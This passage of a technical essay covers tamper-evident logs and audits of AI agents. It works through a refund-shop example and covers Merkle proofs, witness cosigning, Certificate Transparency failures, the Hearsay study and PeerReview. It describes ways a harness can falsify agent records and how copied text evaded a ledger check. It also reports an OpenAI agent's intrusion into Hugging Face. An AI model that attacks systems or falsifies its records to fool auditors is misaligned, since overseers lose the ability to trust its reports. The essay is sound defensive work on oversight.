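The customer still has 371 and now receives the checkpoint "7 entries, 143". To prove that the first four entries haven't changed, the shop sends her a consistency proof, which here is a single number, 606. She combines it with 371 and gets 143.

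The regulator can't use the same proof, because 31 × 186 + 606 = 6,372 leaves 390. The shop therefore gives him a separate checkpoint, "7 entries, 390", which extends his history perfectly. Consistency proofs succeed along each branch of the fork and fail only between the branches. (In the toy tree, the shop could cheat by sending the regulator 359 instead of 606, which would lead from 186 to 143. SHA-256 prevents this.)

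*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie et al., 2013) defines both kinds of proof for the public certificate logs. One fingerprint is enough in this example because four is a power of two, so the old top value is part of the new tree. The code of *ctclient 0.4.5*, a library for checking such logs, contains the standard's other examples, in which going from six entries to seven takes three fingerprints and going from three to seven takes four.

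The top value for the first three refunds, 563, appears nowhere in the seven-entry tree, so the shop has to send the fingerprints of entry 3 (25), entry 4 (55), the first pair (146) and the last three entries together (606). The reader rebuilds the old top value, 563, from 146 and 25, and the new one, 143, from all four fingerprints.

These proofs stay small as the log grows. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. An outsider with a cheap computer can therefore check a very large log.

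Their tree can also prove that a search result is complete. Suppose each node stores the largest refund beneath it, and the fingerprints cover these maximums. The regulator asks for every refund above €500. The shop can skip entries 3 and 4, because their shared maximum is €55, and he can verify that it skipped nothing relevant. But the proof covers only the tree that the shop shows him. In the false tree the largest refund is €90, so the shop can give him an empty list with a valid proof that it is complete.

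### Readers who compare checkpoints

If the customer has a signed checkpoint that reads "4 entries, 371" and the regulator has one that reads "4 entries, 186", the two checkpoints prove that the shop has forked its log. A court wouldn't have to trust the customer or the regulator, since neither could have forged the shop's signature. If the checkpoints have different sizes, the readers ask the shop for a consistency proof between them. A shop that has forked its log can't produce one, but it can claim that its server is down, so the readers need a deadline after which they treat a missing proof as a failure.

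When readers pass checkpoints to one another without a central organiser, engineers call it gossip. How well gossip works depends on how many readers see the false version. If a fraction *p* of them do, two randomly chosen readers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance that at least one of *m* independent comparisons finds the fork is:

1 − (1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))ᵐ

If the shop deceives one reader in ten, readers have about a 98% chance of finding the fork in 20 comparisons. If it deceives one in a thousand, that chance falls to about 4%, and readers need about 1,500 comparisons to raise it to 95%.

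The shop's lie to the regulator is harder to detect. He may be the only one of a thousand readers with the false log, so random comparisons among customers will rarely include him. But he can expose the lie by comparing his log with that of any of the other 999 readers. A reader with a lot at stake should therefore choose for himself whom to compare logs with, and not accept someone the shop recommends.

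In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients have to forward each checkpoint to auditors immediately, because a client who kept one back could later help the operator remove the entry. Not every auditor has to check every checkpoint, but each checkpoint needs some chance of being checked, because the operator can safely falsify one it knows nobody will examine. If auditors pick one checkpoint in ten at random, they miss a single false one 90% of the time, but they miss all of 30 false ones only about 4% of the time.

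Gossip works poorly for a small shop because its customers don't know each other and have no reason to exchange checkpoints. It also detects a fork only after readers have relied on the forked log, and by then the regulator may have closed his inquiry.

### Requiring signatures from witnesses

A witness does the comparing in advance, by signing a checkpoint only if it extends every checkpoint the witness signed before. The open specifications *tlog witness* and *tlog cosignature* describe the request that a log sends and the signature that it gets back. For the refund log, the procedure looks like this:

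1. The shop sends the witness the new checkpoint, "7 entries, 143", with the consistency proof 606.
2. The witness looks up the last checkpoint it signed for this log, "4 entries, 371", and checks the proof.
3. It saves the new checkpoint to disk and only then signs it. If it signed first and crashed, it might forget the signature and later sign a conflicting checkpoint.
4. The shop attaches the signature to the checkpoint.
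5. A reader accepts the checkpoint only if it has enough signatures from witnesses on a list that he chose.

If the shop now asks this witness to sign "7 entries, 390", the witness refuses. The shop can ask other witnesses, so the protection depends on how many signatures readers require.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures on a checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses never sign both, so the shop can't get enough signatures for both checkpoints if at most three witnesses are dishonest. In general, with *N* witnesses, *f* of them dishonest, and a threshold of *k* signatures, a split view is impossible when 2*k* − *N* is greater than *f*.

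A higher threshold protects against more dishonest witnesses but makes the log depend on more witnesses being online. The last column below assumes that each witness is reachable 99% of the time and that outages are independent.

| Signatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Absent witnesses tolerated | Time per year without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No protection, even if all are honest | 5 | Practically none |
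| 6 | 1 | 4 | About 1 second |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | About 1 minute |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | About 1 hour |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | About 37 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | About 35 days |

A threshold of five fails because the shop can have five honest witnesses sign 371 and the other five sign 186. Seven is a sensible threshold, but dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. If three refuse, the other seven must all be reachable at once, which happens only about 93% of the time.

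The gateway can pay a refund as soon as the log store confirms the intent entry, then collect the witnesses' signatures a minute later. If the witnesses are unavailable, the customer still gets her money on time, but outsiders have to wait longer before they can rely on the entry.

Witnesses also can't stop the shop from showing someone an old checkpoint. If the regulator receives last week's checkpoint with all ten signatures, he sees a genuine history that ends before the €900 refund. He has to reject any checkpoint older than, say, an hour.

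### Witnesses under common control

The formula treats dishonest witnesses as independent, but a company that runs four of the ten can make all four sign anything. With a threshold of seven, the log can tolerate only three dishonest witnesses. Witnesses that belong to different companies may still share a cloud provider, an administrator or a software supplier whose faulty update reaches them all.

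Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to running one's own group of witnesses, recommends spreading them over separate failure domains and including the region in each witness's name. This protects against a power cut in one data centre, but it doesn't protect readers from the operator, who holds all the keys. The guide also warns that the supplied software keeps a witness's state only in memory. An honest witness that loses its state in a restart can't tell whether a new checkpoint conflicts with one it signed before, so for this purpose it counts as dishonest.

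The smallest group that tolerates one dishonest witness and one absent one has four members and a threshold of three. For the shop, these could be the accountant, a consumer association, a trade body and a public witness service. A witness sees no refunds or names, only the log's size and top value, so even a competitor could do the job. (The size does reveal how fast the log is growing, and from that a competitor could estimate the number of refunds. If that matters, the shop can add dummy entries.)

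### Two certificate logs that contradicted themselves

Certificate Transparency has the longest public record of this kind of failure. In each of the two cases below, a log signed two contradictory histories, though neither case was an attack.

Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, ran a public log and a separate test log. Edgecombe (2016) reported on 14 May that both logs signed with the same key (*Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*). He had submitted a certificate to the test log and received a receipt that browsers would accept as coming from the public log. More than a day after the date on the receipt, the certificate still wasn't in the public log.

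Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors certificate logs, confirmed the finding. He argued that Izenpe could no longer prove that its log only grew, because anyone could present two checkpoints with valid signatures and no consistency proof between them. He also argued against letting an operator explain away a conflicting checkpoint as the product of a test system, because any dishonest operator could give the same explanation.

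Izenpe admitted that using the same key was a mistake and switched off the test log. It said that only one certificate from a browser-trusted authority was affected, and that the website named in it didn't exist. Chrome removed the public log anyway, effective 30 May. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, called a consistent view of the tree "a critical security requirement". Izenpe shut the log down in October. The refund shop could easily make the same mistake, because it needs a test environment to check its log's coverage. That environment needs its own log key as well as its own bank credentials.

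The second case began with an outage at Amazon's cloud storage service on 28 February 2017. Venafi, a company that sells certificate management software, ran its log on Amazon's cloud:

| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:36 | The log makes its last successful backup |
| 17:38 | Backups begin to fail, but the log keeps growing |
| 18:42 | The log publishes a correct checkpoint with 90,167 entries |
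| 18:55 | Amazon's software automatically shuts down the machine that runs the log |
| 22:22 | The log restarts from the old backup and signs a checkpoint with 90,161 entries |
| 22:25 | Venafi notices and stops it |
| 22:32 | The log publishes a correct checkpoint, again with 90,167 entries |

Although Venafi's log served the wrong checkpoint to nine monitors for only about two minutes, Ayer (2017) published both signed checkpoints the same day in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* and showed that the log couldn't link them. (An STH, or "signed tree head", is a checkpoint in Certificate Transparency.) He also noticed that one position in the log now held a different certificate from the one he had recorded there.

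Engineers then argued about whether such a brief accident justified removing the log. Ben Laurie, who helped write the standard, opposed removal if Venafi could show that its log still contained every certificate it had accepted, because the log would then have met the system's intent, if not its literal requirements. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team replied that the log might have issued receipts while it was running on the wrong history, in which case a certificate could be missing without anyone knowing. Venafi later reported that it had issued no receipts between the wrong checkpoint and the corrected one.

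Ayer's argument for removing the log was the strongest. These logs are valuable because a program can check them without asking anyone for an explanation. The wrong checkpoint will exist forever, and every program that sees it will raise an alarm. To keep the log, somebody would have to build a system of official exceptions and persuade everyone who runs a monitor to use it, and a dishonest operator would try to get an exception too.

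Chrome removed Venafi's log. From 28 March, Chrome stopped counting receipts dated after 18:42 on the day of the outage, which affected fewer than 2,000 certificates (Sleevi, 2017, *Upcoming Log Removal*). Chrome later accepted Venafi's second log (Venafi, *Learning tough lessons about Certificate Transparency and availability*).

The component that signs checkpoints should store the last one separately from the log's backups, and sign only checkpoints that extend it. This rule would have prevented the Venafi failure, because the restored log would have stopped at 22:22 instead of signing.

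Browsers can be strict because certificates carry receipts from several logs, so losing one log rarely breaks a website. The refund shop has only one log. If it accidentally signs conflicting checkpoints, it should close that log and start a new one. The first entry should contain both checkpoints and an explanation, also signed by the accountant, so that readers know which part of the history is in doubt.

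### What a witness would miss

In June 2021 a single wrong bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes how his monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 certificates, rebuilt the tree and got a root hash that differed from the one in the log's signed checkpoint. He traced the error to entry 65,562,066. One bit of that entry's hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, before the log signed the checkpoint.

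The operator had already signed the wrong value and couldn't repair the log, because finding a certificate that matched the damaged fingerprint would have required breaking the hash function. Browsers retired the log, and no website stopped working.

Witnesses would probably have signed Yeti's checkpoint, because they never see the certificates. Each new tree contained the same damaged fingerprint, so the consistency proofs would have been valid. Only someone who downloads the entries and recomputes their fingerprints can find such an error.

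Few people seem to do this work. Ayer reported the Venafi and Yeti failures and confirmed Izenpe's. In July 2025, Valenta withdrew Cloudflare's application to have a group of new logs accepted, because one of them was missing data (*Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, 2025). A member of the Chrome team credited Ayer with that discovery too. Because the system depends so heavily on one person, it is more fragile than you would expect from the number of logs.

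We can also learn little about deliberate split views from the known cases. Venafi's log gave the wrong history to nine monitors, which exist to detect such problems. An attacker would show the false history to one victim and the true one to all the monitors. The newer version of the standard, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), acknowledges that a log can get around its auditing methods by showing different clients inconsistent views.

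### Where witnesses are in use

Web browsers still rely mainly on receipts, as in Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. A receipt is only a log's promise to include the certificate, so it doesn't prove that the certificate is in the tree everyone else sees. Chrome used to require one receipt from a log run by Google, but it dropped that rule. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* explains the role of its replacement, SCT auditing, which checks receipts for certificates that users have encountered. This is close to gossip, except that the browser's maker organises it.

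Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that clients of newer logs check inclusion proofs instead of promises and have stronger protection against split views. His main example is the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records a fingerprint of each published version of a package in the Go programming language. He expects the web to move in the same direction through Merkle Tree Certificates, a design for which an IETF working group has published a draft.

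The witnesses themselves are at an earlier stage. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a plan to start a global network with a device called the ArmoredWitness. Operators can apply to add their logs to shared lists at witness-network.org. One witness that uses these lists, described in Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, updates its copy every 15 minutes. Geomys presents it as a test service that may well have bugs, and its monitoring doesn't page anyone at night. It also runs on the same machine as the firm's production certificate logs, which is fine for testing, but readers of those logs shouldn't count it as an independent witness.

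Messaging services have a similar problem with encryption keys. A service that gives Alice a false key for Bob could read her messages to him, so some services publish a log of their users' keys, an approach called key transparency. The IETF slides *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) divide the checking among three parties. Bob's phone checks his key, an auditor checks the structure of the log, and a witness, which can serve many logs, provides an outside guarantee. The refund log could divide the checking the same way, with the customer checking her own refund.

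SCITT, the framework behind Kamimura's refusal log, gives each registered statement a receipt that proves it is included in a signed tree. The reader still has to check whether others see the same tree, and the witness signatures described above are one way to do so.

So far, agent logs have mostly only made outside checks possible. BioFirewall, aiAuthZ and Halo-record all let an outsider hold the latest fingerprint, but a single holder can vouch only for the version it received. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which named outsiders sign the checkpoints, how many signatures its software requires, and who can change the list of signers.

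### Twelve certificates that nobody was looking for

Even if all ten witnesses are honest and the customer and the regulator both see €900, someone still has to notice that €900 is wrong. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, separates the checks on the operator's behaviour from the check on the entries themselves, and warns that people easily believe they have verified a log after doing only some of these checks.

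Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare, which uses the address for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices, learned of the certificates in September 2025. Fina said that they were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address.

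All twelve certificates were in public logs. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour of issuing them, but one stayed valid for more than three months. The first public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, over 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's reporting programme, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare's team finally reacted on 3 September to *Incident Report*, a message on a public mailing list in which Zhang (2025) noted that three of the certificates were still valid.

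Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates they didn't order, but it reports three failures in its own monitoring. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters couldn't handle the number of legitimate certificates, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because of the resulting noise.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted it, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not by default. Cloudflare also admits that luck played a part, because most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 in this way don't require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked.

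The accountant can avoid Cloudflare's noise problem by setting an alert only for refunds she wouldn't expect, those that exceed the price of the order. This would have picked out the €900 refund and almost nothing else. If she were alerted to every refund above €50, she would soon learn to ignore the alerts. The shop should also test the alert once a month by adding a clearly labelled false entry, such as a €500 refund on a €50 test order, without telling her the date. If she doesn't ask about it within a day, the monitoring has stopped working.

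## Checking the log against a record kept by someone else

The accountant's alert works only for refunds in the log. To find a refund that an employee paid on the bank's website, she needs a record that the shop didn't write.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao turns this limit into a proof about claims. Nobody can check the claim "our agent is safe" against records. A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The shop might claim that every refund the agent paid on Tuesday was no more than the price of the order, as version 16 of its rules requires, and name its own log, its price list and the bank's statement as the records.

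The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.
- A sound rule for deciding never confirms a false claim and never rejects a true one.

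The log alone can't settle whether the claim is true, because two different histories of Tuesday could produce the same log. In both, the agent pays 930 refunds that follow the rules, and the log lists all 930. In the second, the agent also refunds €900 for the €90 headphones, and the log omits it. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the logs are identical, including the signatures. A rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, so whether it confirms or rejects the claim, it will be wrong about one of them.

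Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the accountant's checkpoint would also be the same in both histories.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but dropping it would only strengthen this result, because a party with more ways to lie can make more histories fit the same log. A better objection is that soundness is a very strict standard. Financial auditors accept a small risk of error, and Zhao leaves out the sampling methods they use to control it. A buyer who has dealt with the shop for years may reasonably trust its log, but that trust comes from his experience with the shop, which a stranger reading the same log doesn't have.

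### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and all of them comply | The bank's statement covers every possible refund, and none exceeds the order's price |
| Contradicted | The records establish at least one violation | The agent refunded €900 for order 1182, which cost €90 |
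| Undecidable | Everything else, and the auditor names the missing record | The log shows 930 proper refunds, but the auditor has no bank statement |

One violation is enough to disprove the claim, because it covers every refund made on Tuesday. The 930 compliant entries can't prove it, and more entries wouldn't either, because another refund may be missing from the log.

Auditors need to take more care with violations that consist of something missing. In a worked case with invented records, Zhao describes a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails through a separate authorisation server. One email has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server's log has no approval for it. If the log is complete for that period, this contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log while moving its storage.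 The approval may have existed, so the verdict on that email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure.

An operator who expects a bad verdict could exploit this by losing the evidence. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. For refunds, a contract could settle this in advance by letting the customer win any dispute in which the shop can't produce the record.

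The proof shows the minimum an auditor needs, which may not be enough, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real system. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which relies on the result, requires records of decisions to state what they do not establish. The shop's daily report could likewise state that it doesn't cover payments from the shop's other bank accounts.

### A day with six extra payments

On another day, the shop's log again shows 1,000 attempts, with 930 completed refunds and five unknown outcomes. The bank's statement lists 936 payments to customers.

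The accountant compares the log and the payment record in both directions, which is called two-way reconciliation. She looks for a payment for each refund logged as completed and a log entry for each payment, as financial auditors do when they test for occurrence and completeness. She compares the amount and the receiving account as well as the reference, because otherwise a €900 payment would match a €90 entry with the same reference.

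1. She finds a matching payment for each of the 930 completed refunds. Six payments remain.
2. Four of the six have the references of refunds with unknown outcomes. The gateway adds an entry for each to show that the bank paid it.
3. The fifth unknown refund has no payment on the statement, so the gateway asks the bank about it.
4. The last two payments match no entry in the log.

| | Refunds in the log | Payments on the statement |
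|---|---|---|
| Completed in the log and paid | 930 | 930 |
| Unknown in the log but paid | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown in the log, no payment found | 1 | 0 |
| Paid but not in the log | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 935 | 936 |

The totals differ by only one, but three refunds need an explanation. After the four corrections, the log's own count balances without the two extra payments (934 + 50 + 15 + 1 = 1,000).

Those two payments could have several causes, and most of the evidence that would decide between them is at the bank.

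| Possible cause | What would decide it |
|---|---|
| The refund is from the day before and cleared after midnight | The previous day's log |
| A card company reversed the customer's payment | The type of payment in the bank's records |
| An employee paid it on the bank's website | The login in the bank's records |
| Another program used an old key | The key in the bank's records |
| The gateway paid it, but the entry was lost | The gateway's key at the bank, and a gap in the entry numbers |
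| Someone deleted the entry | The accountant's earlier copy of the log |
| A thief used the gateway's key | The network address at the bank, and the key store's record of use |

Suppose the bank's records show that an employee made one payment on the bank's website and that the other was made with the gateway's key. The employee's payment contradicts any claim that the log contains every refund from the shop's account, but it doesn't affect a claim about the agent. The payment made with the gateway's key is harder to explain, because the accountant finds no gap in the numbering and no entry in her own copy. Either the gateway skipped the entry or someone else used its key.

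The shop may still be able to settle the claim about prices. If the accountant can trace both payments to orders and neither exceeds the price, every refund on the statement followed the rule, whoever made it. If the payment from the gateway's key was too high, the shop can't settle the claim until someone finds out whether the agent requested that payment.

### Can a careful reader do without a second record?

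The bank's statement doesn't show what the model proposed or what information the harness gave it. An auditor usually has only the harness's record of both. In the Hearsay study, Dai and colleagues tested how well people and models can check such a record by reading it.

The researchers first looked for better records in sixteen agent frameworks. Thirteen kept no tamper-evident record, and three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model inspected the source code and had to quote the file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. The survey needed public source code, so it doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code. The researchers also added a hash chain to aider, but the chain still verified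 on all 28 runs in which they made aider write false entries.

The reading test used 115 records of coding agents at work and a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three models and a panel of twenty people judged the originals and copies without seeing them side by side.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Untouched originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
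| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate comes with many false alarms. If 10 records in 100 were altered, it would flag eight or nine of them and about 38 of the 90 unaltered ones, so roughly four in five warnings would be wrong.

The models understood the records well enough to name the fault the coding agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a run may therefore get an accurate summary with unjustified confidence in its sources.

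The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions, could not reliably pick out the altered one. A model from another company later picked correctly 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. Readers would probably catch clumsy alterations more often, but a log also has to withstand careful ones.

### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then gave the auditor a second record. One program sat between the harness and the model and saved every request and reply. Another recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this record.

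Their check applies the accountant's two-way reconciliation to text. Items that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the harness's record, and items that appear only in that record were invented or changed.

| Test | Alterations found | Untouched records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
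| Runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions are necessary because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes to or from the model. Most of the 37 false alarms came from the output of a run's last tool call, which the harness saves but has no reason to send to the model. The researchers had specified this exemption for one record format but extended it to two others after seeing the records, so the figure of 1 in 115 is too optimistic. The test with GPT-5.5 is better evidence because they fixed every rule before the runs. It produced no false alarms in 84 records, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The check for omissions did report 15 of those records, but correctly, because they lacked the tool calls that SWE-agent refuses and doesn't save.

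The researchers also tried to defeat their own check. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try 100 times to add an invented item that the check would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the text. A stricter version, in which each ledger item can match only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The shop needs the same rule for its refunds. If two log entries can match one bank payment, an administrator can hide an invented refund by copying a genuine reference.

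A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the saved traffic matched the false record. The other half of the ledger held the test process's own result code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, the shop's harness could report to the model that the bank had refused a payment when the bank had made it, and only the bank's own record would show the payment.

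The ledger's operator could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. This check protects an outsider only if the provider and the operator are different companies, because an AI company that tests its own model in its own harness holds both copies.

The study covers fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator. A week-long run would probably contain more text that comes only from the harness, such as summaries of earlier work, and so need more exemptions. The ledger recorded only a result code for the last tool's output, not its content. In the refund shop, that last output is often the bank's confirmation, so the ledger can't replace the bank's statement.

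### Signed commitments between the parties

When the shop's log and the bank's statement disagree, an outsider has to decide which to believe. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) solves this by having each party to a message commit to its own log. Every message and every acknowledgement carries a signed fingerprint of its sender's log.

In the toy hash chain, the €900 refund is entry 2. The gateway sends the bank the payment instruction, the previous fingerprint, 47, and a signed statement that entry 2 has the fingerprint 377. The bank repeats the calculation for €900 and also gets 377, so it knows that the gateway logged that amount. If the shop later presents a log with €90 for entry 2, the bank can show a court the signed 377. The shop gets equally strong evidence from the bank's acknowledgement, in case the bank denies receiving the instruction.

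The shop can't introduce this alone, because the bank would have to check each commitment and refuse any instruction without a valid one. An ordinary statement is much easier to get, but if it disagrees with the shop's log, neither record proves which is right.

PeerReview also assigns several other machines to check each machine. They regularly fetch its log, feed the recorded inputs into a trusted copy of its software and compare the outputs. The paper calls these checkers witnesses, but they do much more than the witnesses that sign checkpoints. The method never produces proof against a machine that behaved correctly. It eventually detects every fault that affects a correct machine, as long as the checked machine or at least one of its checkers is honest. If a machine stays silent, the others can only suspect it, because the message may be late. The shop has the same problem with a refund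 whose outcome is unknown.

### Replaying what the software did

PeerReview requires programmers to adapt each application. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that logs the software's inputs and their exact timing. An auditor replays the log on a trusted copy of the same software. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's recording program, because an altered log conflicts with the signed commitments that other parties hold, and if the operator alters the software, the replay produces different messages from those in the log.

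The researchers tested the idea on Counter-Strike, an online shooting game with many cheaters. They examined 26 real cheats and found that the method would detect all of them. It would detect four of these however they were built, but the other 22 might escape if a programmer rebuilt them to run outside the virtual machine, for instance by sending false mouse movements into it. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can't verify inputs that come from the player's own computer.

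Replay also can't detect errors in the agreed software. The shop's original gateway checked refunds only against a €1,000 limit, so it would approve the €900 refund in every replay.

Language models are harder to replay than games, since the same prompt may produce different replies and the model usually runs on someone else's computers. An auditor could treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the harness. This would expose a harness that received a request for €900 and logged €90, but the auditor would need the provider's copy of the reply to confirm that the model requested €900.

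All this checking adds network traffic, processing and storage. In a test of PeerReview with an email system, five checkers per machine raised the average traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A file server with two checkers handled about a third of its usual requests, unless the checkers waited for quiet periods. The virtual machine reduced the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of compressed log per player per hour. Faster computers have made this overhead less of an obstacle, but storage still matters. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though removing repeated copies would have reduced this to 1.08 times. Using a bank statement adds almost no overhead for the shop because the bank keeps the record anyway.

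### Collusion, shared errors and privacy

A second record helps only if whoever keeps it isn't cooperating with the person who wants to hide something. In PeerReview, a faulty machine can protect another by not reporting the messages it received. In the refund shop, an employee could invent a return of headphones and refund €90 to a friend, who won't complain. The payment appears in both the log and the bank's statement, and every field matches. To detect the fraud, the accountant needs a warehouse record showing whether the headphones came back.

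Records that nobody has tampered with can also share an error. If the agent mistakenly requests a payment of €900 instead of €90, the harness, the gateway and the bank all record €900, because they all take the amount from the same request. Matching records therefore show only that the bank received the request correctly. Checking the amount itself requires comparing it with something the agent didn't supply, such as the price of the order.

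*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against using the word "verified" on its own. A report should state who checked the action, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent. If the checker was not fully independent, the report should also state the assumptions the checker and the agent shared. For example, "Matched with the bank's statement, amounts not compared with order prices" gives a buyer much more information than "verified".

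Copying records to outsiders creates a privacy problem. A ledger of all model traffic contains everything customers wrote, including details such as a remark about an illness. PeerReview recommends excluding any component that handles private text or cryptographic keys from the audit, because the checkers can read the state of audited components. This protects the data but leaves the excluded components unchecked. Zhao suggests that a second record should keep only the fields needed to apply the decision rule, with limits on access and storage time. For a claim about prices, those fields are the order number, the amount, the date and the payment reference.

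*When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a separate view of the log for each group of readers. Auditors see policy versions and overrides, while a customer sees only the action that concerns her, the reason for it, the company responsible and a way to object.

### Actions that leave nothing outside

An agent's refunds are unusually easy to check because a bank records every payment. Many of the agent's other actions have a weaker outside record or none.

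| Action | Possible outside record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a customer an email | The mail provider's delivery log, and the customer's copy | Whether a person or the agent wrote it, if they share an account |
| Reading a customer's file | The access log of a separately run document store | What the agent did with the contents |
| Refusing a refund | A complaint from the customer | Refusals that nobody complains about |
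| Changing an order in the shop's own database | None, unless someone else runs the database | Everything |

The shop can create a second record for some of these actions, for example by emailing customers whenever the agent refuses a refund or changes an order. The email has to come from a system that the agent can't switch off. Without such a record, the shop can't check whether the log contains every change to an order, and it shouldn't advertise that it does.

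### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much investigators can recover from several incomplete records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that analysis agents had gone through "the full attacker action log", which had more than 17,000 recorded events. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a longer technical report followed on 27 July and described the evidence more cautiously.

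Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a description of how the attack was reconstructed. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face took these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, and correlated them with logs from its own platform. Hugging Face could decipher most of the attacker's encrypted payloads.

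So the figure counts only recovered actions and may be incomplete, and the contents of some payloads remained unknown. Actions that appear in both sets of logs are well established, but investigators depend on a record from the attacker's side for those that appear only in the sandbox logs. In Zhao's terms, the evidence can contradict a claim that the agent never touched a certain server, but it can support a claim that the agent did nothing else only if the logs covered every route it could have taken.

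Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. If the systems had logged only successful actions, investigators would have had no record of most of the attack, including the attempts that show what the agent was looking for.

OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, contributed to the technical report, as Fortune also notes. Its records probably made the reconstruction more complete, because it could see what its models were doing before they reached Hugging Face. But the parts of the report that rely on what OpenAI supplied are not an independent check on OpenAI's account.
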